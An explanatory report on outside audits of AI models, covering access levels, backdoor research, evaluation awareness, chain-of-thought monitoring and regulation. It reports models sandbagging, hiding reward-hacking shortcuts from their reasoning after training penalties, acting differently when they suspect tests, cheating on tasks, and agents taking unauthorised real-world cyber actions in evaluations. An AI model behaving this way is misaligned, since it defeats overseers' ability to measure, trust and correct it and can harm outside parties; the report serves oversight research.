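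NASA's engineers did not find a software defect that explained the complaints. When the results came out in 2011, the U.S. Department of Transportation said NHTSA was considering research into the reliability of electronic controls and rules to require brake override systems and event data recorders.

Lawyers for crash victims later hired their own experts, who had longer with the code. Their lead software expert, Michael Barr, told an Oklahoma jury in 2013 about numerous defects. The Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) reproduces his summary, in which he wrote that his team had found a main processor malfunction that NASA had looked for and could not find. He wrote that it opens the throttle without any action by the driver while the engine keeps running normally, and that no fail-safe reliably detected it.

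Part of the explanation may be how much code each team saw. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of the official investigation, NASA evaluated only parts of the source code. The consultancy also reports testimony that a large share of the fail-safes could stop working at the moment the driver lost control of the throttle, and that a Toyota programmer had called the code "spaghetti-like" in 2007.

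People still dispute what the first review showed. Barr stresses that NASA never ruled software out. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) accuses transportation secretary Ray LaHood of presenting the results as clearing Toyota's electronics. It points out that NASA itself had found ways for the throttle to open against the driver's command without recording a fault code.

The second review also has gaps. Barr's evidence came from one side of a lawsuit, and he doubted that anyone could obtain his 800-page report outside the court system, so it is hard for other engineers to check. Showing that a defect can open a throttle doesn't prove that it did so in a particular crash.

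An auditor can still learn from the case that access to the code isn't enough without time to study it. The sandbagging auditors had the same problem with Oak.

### Which access answers which question

To check that a component is the one the developer described, an auditor needs the developer's records more than access to its internals. One harmless model in the sandbagging game, Yew, was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked much bigger than it was. The auditors had its weights, but they were 95 percent sure it was sandbagging because it performed like a small model. The rules barred them from working out where it came from, and a training record would have shown immediately that it wasn't sandbagging.

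An auditor can repeat a test with query access alone, but checking *whether the reported tests were run as stated* also requires the settings and the full transcripts. Anyone who read only the summary of Anthropic's audit would have missed two of the three saboteurs, even though the evidence against them was in the files.

Black-box access is most useful for judging whether the component behaves acceptably in use. Queries alone revealed the cheating rates and the stroke models' flaws. White-box access adds most when the auditor has to consider the worst case. The auditor would use gradients to look for requests that slip past the request filter, and would train the chatbot behind it on a few correct answers to see what it could do if it stopped holding back.

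The evidence is most mixed on *whether the developer's account is complete and honest*. Internal tools found some hidden behaviours that chat missed, but better questioning of the model found more. Training data helped in both experiments that gave auditors access to it, so it deserves more attention than it usually gets. However, a developer could defeat that check by removing the incriminating examples first, and an auditor with full access can still miss some flaws.

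## What can stay hidden from an auditor with full access?

An auditor who has the request filter's weights can calculate the score it gives any request and see every intermediate number. But those numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, so the auditor learns how the filter handles the requests they try and has to guess how it handles others.

Suppose the filter lets through any request that contains one particular string of 16 lower-case letters. There are 26¹⁶ possible strings, or about 4 × 10²², so an auditor who tried a million a second would need about 1.4 billion years to try them all. The weights must encode the string somehow, but that helps only an auditor who knows how to find it.

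Interpretability tools, which aim to make a model's internal activity understandable, close only part of this gap. For example, an auditor builds a deception probe from collected cases of a model lying and telling the truth, so the probe targets only the kinds of lying the auditor thought to include. It may also respond to something that merely accompanied the lies, as the probes in the sandbagging game did.

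A sparse autoencoder needs no examples of the flaw an auditor is looking for, but somebody has to label the features it finds, and a label can be wrong or too vague to use. If no feature for sabotage becomes active, the model may be harmless or the tool may have failed to detect sabotage.

### Back doors that no inspection can find

A back door in a model is a hidden way to change its answers, known only to whoever planted it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trains certain models can plant a back door that no efficient inspection will detect, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof depends, like modern encryption, on the assumption that some mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

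The full-access result covers two simple kinds of classifier, those trained with the Random Fourier Features method and certain random networks with a single hidden layer. A separate result covers any model, but only against an auditor limited to querying it.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the full-access result to some networks with many layers. The proof applies only if the first layer keeps fixed random values throughout training and the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Language models normally adjust their first layer during training, so the proof doesn't cover a request filter built from a language model. Bogdanov and colleagues consider an earlier extension to some language models far from practical. They also point out that, in one of the 2022 results, someone without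 the secret could fool the classifier at least as well as the person who planted the back door.

These proofs describe a worst case, in which a trainer deliberately uses cryptography to deceive. A back door may also come from a third party who slips bad examples into the training data, and the auditor is then better placed. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model can learn the secret rule from labelled examples, so can a defender who has the weights and as many examples as the attacker used. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no back door both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the weights don't supply the examples, so someone first has to catch the back door in action or find the planted data.

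Another reply is that people wash their hands without first looking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison to explain how the buyer of a model, such as a tax office, might neutralise a back door without finding it. The idea comes from a trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gets a random 15 percent of its sums wrong. To add *x* and *y*, the user

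1. picks a random number *u*;
2. has the program work out *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*;
3. has the program add the two results, so that *u* cancels out.

The program never receives the original sum, so an error on that sum does no harm. Each attempt needs three correct sums, so it succeeds at least 61 percent of the time (0.85³). The majority answer from 101 attempts is right about 99 percent of the time.

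Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the right answers nearly follow certain simple rules, such as a linear formula or a shallow decision tree. The methods need only query access and don't assume the model is trustworthy. But no simple rule determines whether a message asks for help with a weapon, so the proofs offer little for the request filter so far.

The 2022 paper considers cruder defences. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a back door, unless whoever planted it knew how much noise to expect. A little further training may not remove the back door. The client could also supply the random numbers used in training, or take the seed from a public lottery, and require proof that the training ran correctly. Producing that proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself.

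### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It threatens tests as Volkswagen's emissions software did, but it can arise without anyone programming it. A model with this ability could also sandbag only during tests.

Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often its written reasoning mentions a possible test. *SayDo* (2026) did this for models given hazardous tasks in simulated robot control. Where the reasoning was visible, it mentioned a suspected test in 19 percent of episodes that called for a single reply and 6 percent of those in which the model continued to control the robot. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others.

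If that gap reflects cause and effect, a model that suspected every test and never suspected real use would score 24 percent in testing and 39 percent in real use. Running more tests would not reveal the difference. But the model may have mentioned tests more often when the danger was obvious, in cases where it would have refused anyway. *SayDo* reports no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the expected response to the test, then decided that doing the task probably was, and went ahead.

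Findings differ on how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models that mention tests more often tend to behave more safely, and other work in which adding or removing such remarks hardly changed the answers of openly available models. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes the opposite danger, that a model may do something unethical to solve a scenario it takes for a puzzle. An auditor therefore can't assume that models always behave worse in real use than in tests, or always better.

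Counting a model's remarks about being tested also misses any awareness it doesn't write down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare, but judged that models were probably sometimes aware without mentioning it. *SayDo* found no sign of awareness in summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning. Yet in Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The tests may have differed, or the summaries may have left the remarks out. Anthropic says the suspicion makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

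Access to a model's weights helps an auditor somewhat when the model may recognise that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model showed that it recognised tests about 13 percent of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The researchers found internal features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" that had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests much less and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of its improvement.

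An auditor would have needed the model's weights to run that experiment. But the altered model was not the one customers used, and the researchers could suppress only the features they had identified. Anthropic could not rule out that awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

Sandbagging is even harder to measure in a model that nobody has trained to do it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, examined Anthropic's evidence that Claude Mythos Preview was not capable enough to evade monitoring. Its reviewer agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions but called this evidence fairly weak, because the model had plausibly recognised many of the tests and the testers may not have drawn out its full ability. Training a model on a correct answer can restore hidden ability, as it did in the sandbagging game, but only if the auditor has a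 correct answer.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that auditors replace scores with conclusions limited to the conditions they tested. It cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

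### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Auditors read a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking as well as awareness. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that this can be far more effective at catching reward hacking than watching the model's actions and outputs alone. It works only if training has not discouraged the model from mentioning the hacking in its reasoning.

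Google reported an example of that failure in October 2026, in the safety report it published alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run that did not feed into any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

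If those signs give a fair count, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. An auditor who searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have concluded that they had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, such talk stayed roughly constant, so the penalty almost certainly caused the drop in talk.

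A model that rarely admits to taking shortcuts may seldom take them, or its training may have taught it not to mention them. An auditor who reads a model's reasoning therefore also needs its training history, including what the scoring system received at each stage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar problem at Anthropic. An error exposed the model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, to the scoring system in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. One commenter argued that it probably did no harm, because the episodes involved things like office tasks, which the system would score on the result.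 Another replied that a scoring model could easily mark down a stated plan to cheat. Only someone with the scoring instructions could tell which commenter is right.

Causes other than training can make a model's reasoning uninformative. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet.

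### Records that come from the developer

An auditor can measure the weights directly but has to get the training history from the developer. Brundage and colleagues say that audits at their lower assurance levels rely heavily on what the company supplies. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

One safeguard is for the auditor, not the developer, to choose which records to examine. According to the critique of Anthropic's error, checking 100 random examples of what the scoring system received would probably have exposed it. If 8 percent of episodes were faulty, the chance of missing them all is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. An earlier error affected less than 0.01 percent of episodes, so 100 random checks would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding it. As with sampled training segments, random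 selection is good at finding common faults but likely to miss rare ones.

The reviewer must also know what to look for, and the sample must come from a complete list, which the developer keeps. The critique suggests a further check, which a computer could run on a large scale, of changing only the reasoning in a training example and seeing whether the score changes.

Tamper-evident logs would stop a developer from secretly rewriting its records. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry alters every hash that follows. If the developer regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider, the outsider can detect later edits. Donaghy and colleagues published a hash for every step of Open-1B's training, which shows that this is workable for a whole training run. Such a log does not show that an entry was true when the developer wrote it, or that the developer logged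 everything.

Some experimental evidence supports using several teams. In the January 2026 auditing game, a person reading transcripts identified two saboteurs that the automated auditor's summary had missed. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's released models, which exposed each company's models to tests that its own staff had not designed. But teams that receive the same incomplete records will all miss what the records leave out.

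Protected whistleblowers could supply some of the omitted information, because staff know things that aren't in any log. Outsiders learned of the Toyota programmer's complaint about the throttle code through a lawsuit, years after the programmer made it. This one case doesn't show how often protection would bring such information out sooner. Whistleblowers can report only what somebody inside has noticed, so they could not have reported Anthropic's scoring error while the company's staff were unaware of it.

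## How much access do outside auditors get in practice?

Few auditors get close to full access. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of the most capable AI models had no more access than ordinary users. A few tested models before release, but rarely more than a few weeks ahead, and some had only days to do the work. Evaluators hardly ever saw training data, a model's internal activity or even basic documents about its training.

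Evaluators had trouble even with simple queries. Companies limited how many requests they could send, updated models halfway through a test, or swapped in weaker versions without notice when servers were busy. They also often declined to rule out training on the evaluators' questions, which may raise a model's score on the next test without making it any safer.

Staff of METR and Apollo Research, two outside evaluators, helped write the paper. They know these problems first-hand, but they would also benefit if companies gave evaluators more access.

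### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels rank audits by how much confidence they justify. The last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
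| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal information, samples of training logs and data, interviews across several teams | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data, detailed logs, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
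| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they use the company's documents as a guide but rely on evidence they gather themselves, and they check that the model they test is the one in service. At AAL-3, they still assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms treaties, which has to work even if one side is trying hard to cheat.

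Brundage and colleagues placed the best current work at AAL-1 and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has published unusually full accounts of its dealings with companies. Two of these accounts review Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own will contribute to a later catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues count one of them, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first AAL-1 audits. The other is *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). A third account, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers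 four companies.

| Subject | Period | What METR could see | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Anthropic) | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Anthropic's unredacted report, its internal review of that report, sample test data, answers to questions | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Anthropic's unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic could veto the whole review; METR reworded one minor point |
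| Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information on how staff used and monitored AI | No right to approve the report, but each company could redact its own information or withdraw silently |

### What the Anthropic reviews found

In the first review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, as it had done with OpenAI for GPT-5. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its dangerous abilities, and that training had not penalised the model for mentioning deception or reward hacking in its reasoning. METR asked that Anthropic's staff be able to read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could notice. It also arranged to interview employees who had not seen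 the answers and compare what they believed with what Anthropic had written.

METR managed only one such interview before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistency. This is weak evidence, because if one in five of the relevant staff knew that an answer was false, a single interview would have a 20 percent chance of reaching one of them. Ten interviews would have an 89 percent chance.

METR achieved more by asking follow-up questions. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report. As with the accidental penalty in Google's training run, an auditor who had accepted the first answer could have trusted the model's reasoning too much.

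A draft of METR's review listed 23 issues and the final version 12, since Anthropic had dealt with many of them in the meantime.

The 2026 review exposed weaknesses in evidence that Anthropic was relying on. The company's case that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. According to Anthropic's document on the model, three of them first said the model could likely be made to do so within three months, and two said this was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and the company reported the result as 0 of 16. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured the five.

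Anthropic also told METR about problems that its report did not mention. A test of how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological flaws, and the model's true ability was probably lower than the published figure. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in the other experiments. An automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had also failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks, though Anthropic's staff had done a basic manual check of those.

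In its own tests, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on software tasks, compared with five for the previous model. The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs used different software and different checks for cheating.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about one of the four main claims behind that conclusion, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that auditors don't have before a model's release.

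In a third review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

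All three reviews accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found fault with its argument. The conclusion may have been right even though the argument was poor. A hostile review would also have been harder to publish, at least in the Opus 4.6 engagement, where Anthropic could veto publication. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if it had never appeared.

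Outside review of these reports has not become routine. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance could request an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not.

### Four companies at once

METR had more editorial freedom in the four-company project. It sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only small edits for accuracy or to add information. The project studied "rogue deployments", in which a group of AI agents runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

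According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the depth of access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. The project has some features of an AAL-2 audit, because it examined how companies use AI internally rather than one model at release. It falls short of AAL-2 in other ways, since the assessment window was one month and METR says it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

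A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, so it also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR's openness about this helps readers, who can treat the absence of criticism of any one company as weak evidence.

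A company quietly leaving the pilot may do more damage than Anthropic's veto over the Opus 4.6 review, because nobody outside would learn of the exit, while the review's existence would have been known to everyone.

### Apollo Research and the government testers

Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. METR needed permission to talk to Apollo about what it had seen, so auditors of the same company can't assume they are free to share findings.

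Two government bodies also test models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The American centre, CAISI, has voluntary testing agreements with developers, and in 2025 the government refocused CAISI's work on national security. CAISI could examine DeepSeek V4 Pro without an agreement because anyone can download that model's weights.

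Brundage and colleagues describe the deepest access they knew any of these four organisations had received by January 2026. It consisted of queries, the model's chain of thought, versions trained not to refuse requests, limited internal documents, one staff interview and private statements from the company. It did not include the weights or the training data.

Versions without safeguards are still valuable because they show what a model could do if its safeguards failed. The AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

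### When the auditor makes the mistake

Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves do harm. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute was comparing two of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. It ran seven models on them in a total of 122 runs and gave the agents open internet access.

Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its cyber safeguards off, took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into public open-source software.

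Out-Law reports that the institute ended the tests, isolated the affected systems and cut off everyone's access to the models later the same day. According to CyberScoop, it accepted that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour but said the models had gone further than it expected. OpenAI said Irregular, a private testing firm, had also recently reported models going beyond the limits of its tests. In October the institute described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

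The institute made a smaller error in a test it reported in December 2026. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, but a setup error had given them extra access at the start. The result can't show how often they would have succeeded without that access. The institute disclosed the error, so readers could allow for it. Outsiders need to check auditors' work too, which is possible only if auditors publish how they ran their tests.

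### The developers' position

Developers broadly accept outside testing but want to limit its role. The Frontier Model Forum holds that third-party assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but do not replace them. It argues that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely.

The Forum says outsiders can confirm the developer's findings, test the same claims with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. In that last role, an outsider is closer to a contractor than an auditor. The Forum also says that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, and that training data and weights need protection.

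The Forum is right that outsiders could not replace internal teams, because a company has to test its models throughout development and an audit lasting a few weeks cannot do that. It is harder to settle who should decide what information auditors need. Anthropic corrected its statement about pressure on the chain of thought because METR asked for details that the company had not thought to look into. If Anthropic alone had decided what METR needed, the error might have gone uncorrected.

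The Forum also recognises a weakness in reviews of a developer's safety argument, the kind of review METR did for Anthropic. The documents describe how a system should work, but the system may behave differently under stress, and reviewers who can't test it may not find out.

### The security objection

Developers also worry about theft. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run a model without its maker's safeguards, and a leak can't be undone. In 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

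Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts to rate how much each kind of access to a model could help an attacker. They did this for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They rated reading the weights as a high risk for theft, and permission to change them as a high risk for tampering. Plain queries still carry a medium risk of theft, because a rival can train a copy on a model's answers.

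Training data was rated a high risk for accidental exposure and for helping rivals reproduce a developer's methods. Companies may therefore be most reluctant to share some of the evidence that was most useful in the auditing experiments.

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They describe how useful each kind of access would be to an attacker, but not how often attacks happen. Apart from LLaMA, most of the paper's examples of real incidents involve customers, employees, contractors or criminals rather than people checking a model. The risk from auditors is real, but it is too poorly measured to be used to decide how much access they should get.

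### Access without handing over the model

The taskforce proposes that developers and auditors adopt three shared access tiers, AL1 to AL3, which are separate from the AALs and correspond roughly to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A contract could then name a tier, so the two sides would not have to argue over what "adequate access" means. Each tier would come with controls, such as passwords that expire automatically, logs of every session, security checks on staff, and systems from which nobody can copy files. These remain proposals, though companies already use many of the controls elsewhere.

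Auditors could also work on the developer's premises or on computers that the developer monitors. Companies do something similar in mergers, when a "clean team" reads a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. The evaluators to whom Amodei has promised employee-like access would be in a comparable position at Anthropic.

A simpler arrangement has already worked on a small scale. Anthropic let METR read the passages it had removed from its sabotage risk reports, and METR told the public whether the removals were justified. METR judged that four of the five removals in the Opus 4.6 report protected commercially sensitive information, and that the fifth, which Anthropic had labelled as a matter of public safety, also protected the company's operational security. None was important to METR's conclusions. In the earlier review, METR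 persuaded Anthropic to publish a summary of some information it had planned to withhold. Readers learn whether anything important was removed, although they have to trust METR's judgement.

For tests on the model itself, a more technical answer is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. An audit in an enclave could work as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
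2. The chip loads the program and produces a signed hash of it, so that each side can check that nobody has changed it.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

The enclave keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the test questions hidden from the developer, so the developer can't train on them. It could also calculate a hash of the weights it received. If the public service reliably reported a hash of its own weights, the auditor could compare the two and confirm that customers were using the tested model.

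Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this kind of mutually protected test on Nvidia's H100 chips, using software from OpenMined, according to Brundage and colleagues. So far it has worked only on small systems not in commercial use.

How well an enclave protects the weights depends on what the enclave releases. A score on a 1,000-question test has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits. Open-1B's 1.6 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, take up 25.6 billion bits, so an auditor would need at least 2.5 billion such scores to extract them all.

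But a score alone is often not enough for an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but a summary can leave out the evidence that matters, as it did in Anthropic's game with the planted saboteurs. An auditor may still need to read the transcripts, perhaps in a room at the developer's offices where nobody can take copies away.

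## What do laws and voluntary agreements require of audits?

METR could read Anthropic's unredacted reports only because Anthropic let it. A law could specify in advance who needs an audit and what the auditor may see, but few laws do so yet. The main American agreement is voluntary, and California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans but don't require outside checks of them. The European Union's AI Act will require an outside assessor for some uses of AI starting in December 2027.

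### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company commits to four layers of control:

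1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended";
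4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The accord isn't legally binding, though CBS News reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review notes that it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six signatories met the administration's AI task force. Under the resulting White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

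The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. They also have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The phrase "operating as intended" also limits what an audit must establish, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose Anthropic's stated control is that the request filter scores every conversation and that staff review each flagged account within a day. An auditor could confirm both from the logs without finding out how many requests for help with weapons get past the filter. The accord would also allow a more ambitious auditor to read the phrase as a reason to attack the filter.

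The accord leaves most other questions to the companies, including who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, how to test, how much access to give and whether anyone must publish the results, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards as long as the government can still verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

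OpenAI's plans are an early example of how a company interprets the third layer. In November it named four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and said their work would support its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them, depending on the evaluation, some of the resources its own researchers use, including saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. That is much more access than outside evaluators had at the end of 2025. But OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds such as security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

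### When the EU requires an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for data quality, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. Who carries out the assessment depends on the kind of system.

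The first kind is AI that is a regulated product, or part of one, and counts as high-risk because the law already requires an outside body to assess the product. A model that recommends infusion rates to a hospital would normally be of this kind, as a medical device. The outside body checks the AI requirements along with the other requirements for the product. It is called a notified body because a national government has notified the European Commission of its competence.

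The Act also lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and running essential infrastructure. In seven of the eight, providers check their own quality management and technical documents against the Act and do not have to involve an outsider.

The eighth area is biometrics, which includes recognising faces at a distance and inferring emotions. A provider in this area may assess itself only if it has fully applied official European standards, or specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place. If neither exists, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must have a notified body do the assessment.

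The Act's requirements for outside assessment don't follow how much harm a failure could do. A learned component that keeps a city's gas supply safe can go into service on its maker's own assessment, while a system that guesses shoppers' emotions may need an outsider's approval. According to the Act's preamble, professional certifiers' experience is in product safety, so lawmakers limited outside assessment of systems outside that field, at least at first.

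The 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the standards were not ready.

### What a notified body may demand

Annex VII of the Act sets out what a notified body can see, and it goes further than any American rule. The assessor's powers increase in steps:

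1. The assessor examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system.
2. Where its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
3. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out tests itself.
4. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters (the weights).

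The same rules on data, tests and model access apply when a notified body assesses AI in a regulated product. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

Putting data ahead of weights fits the auditing experiments fairly well, since training data helped the auditors who had it and internal tools gave mixed results. The fourth step is weak because an assessor gets the model only after showing that everything else has failed to settle the question, but a model that sandbags produces test results that appear to settle it. A notified body that accepted the poor scores of Cedar, the sandbagging model that further training exposed, would have had no grounds to request the model.

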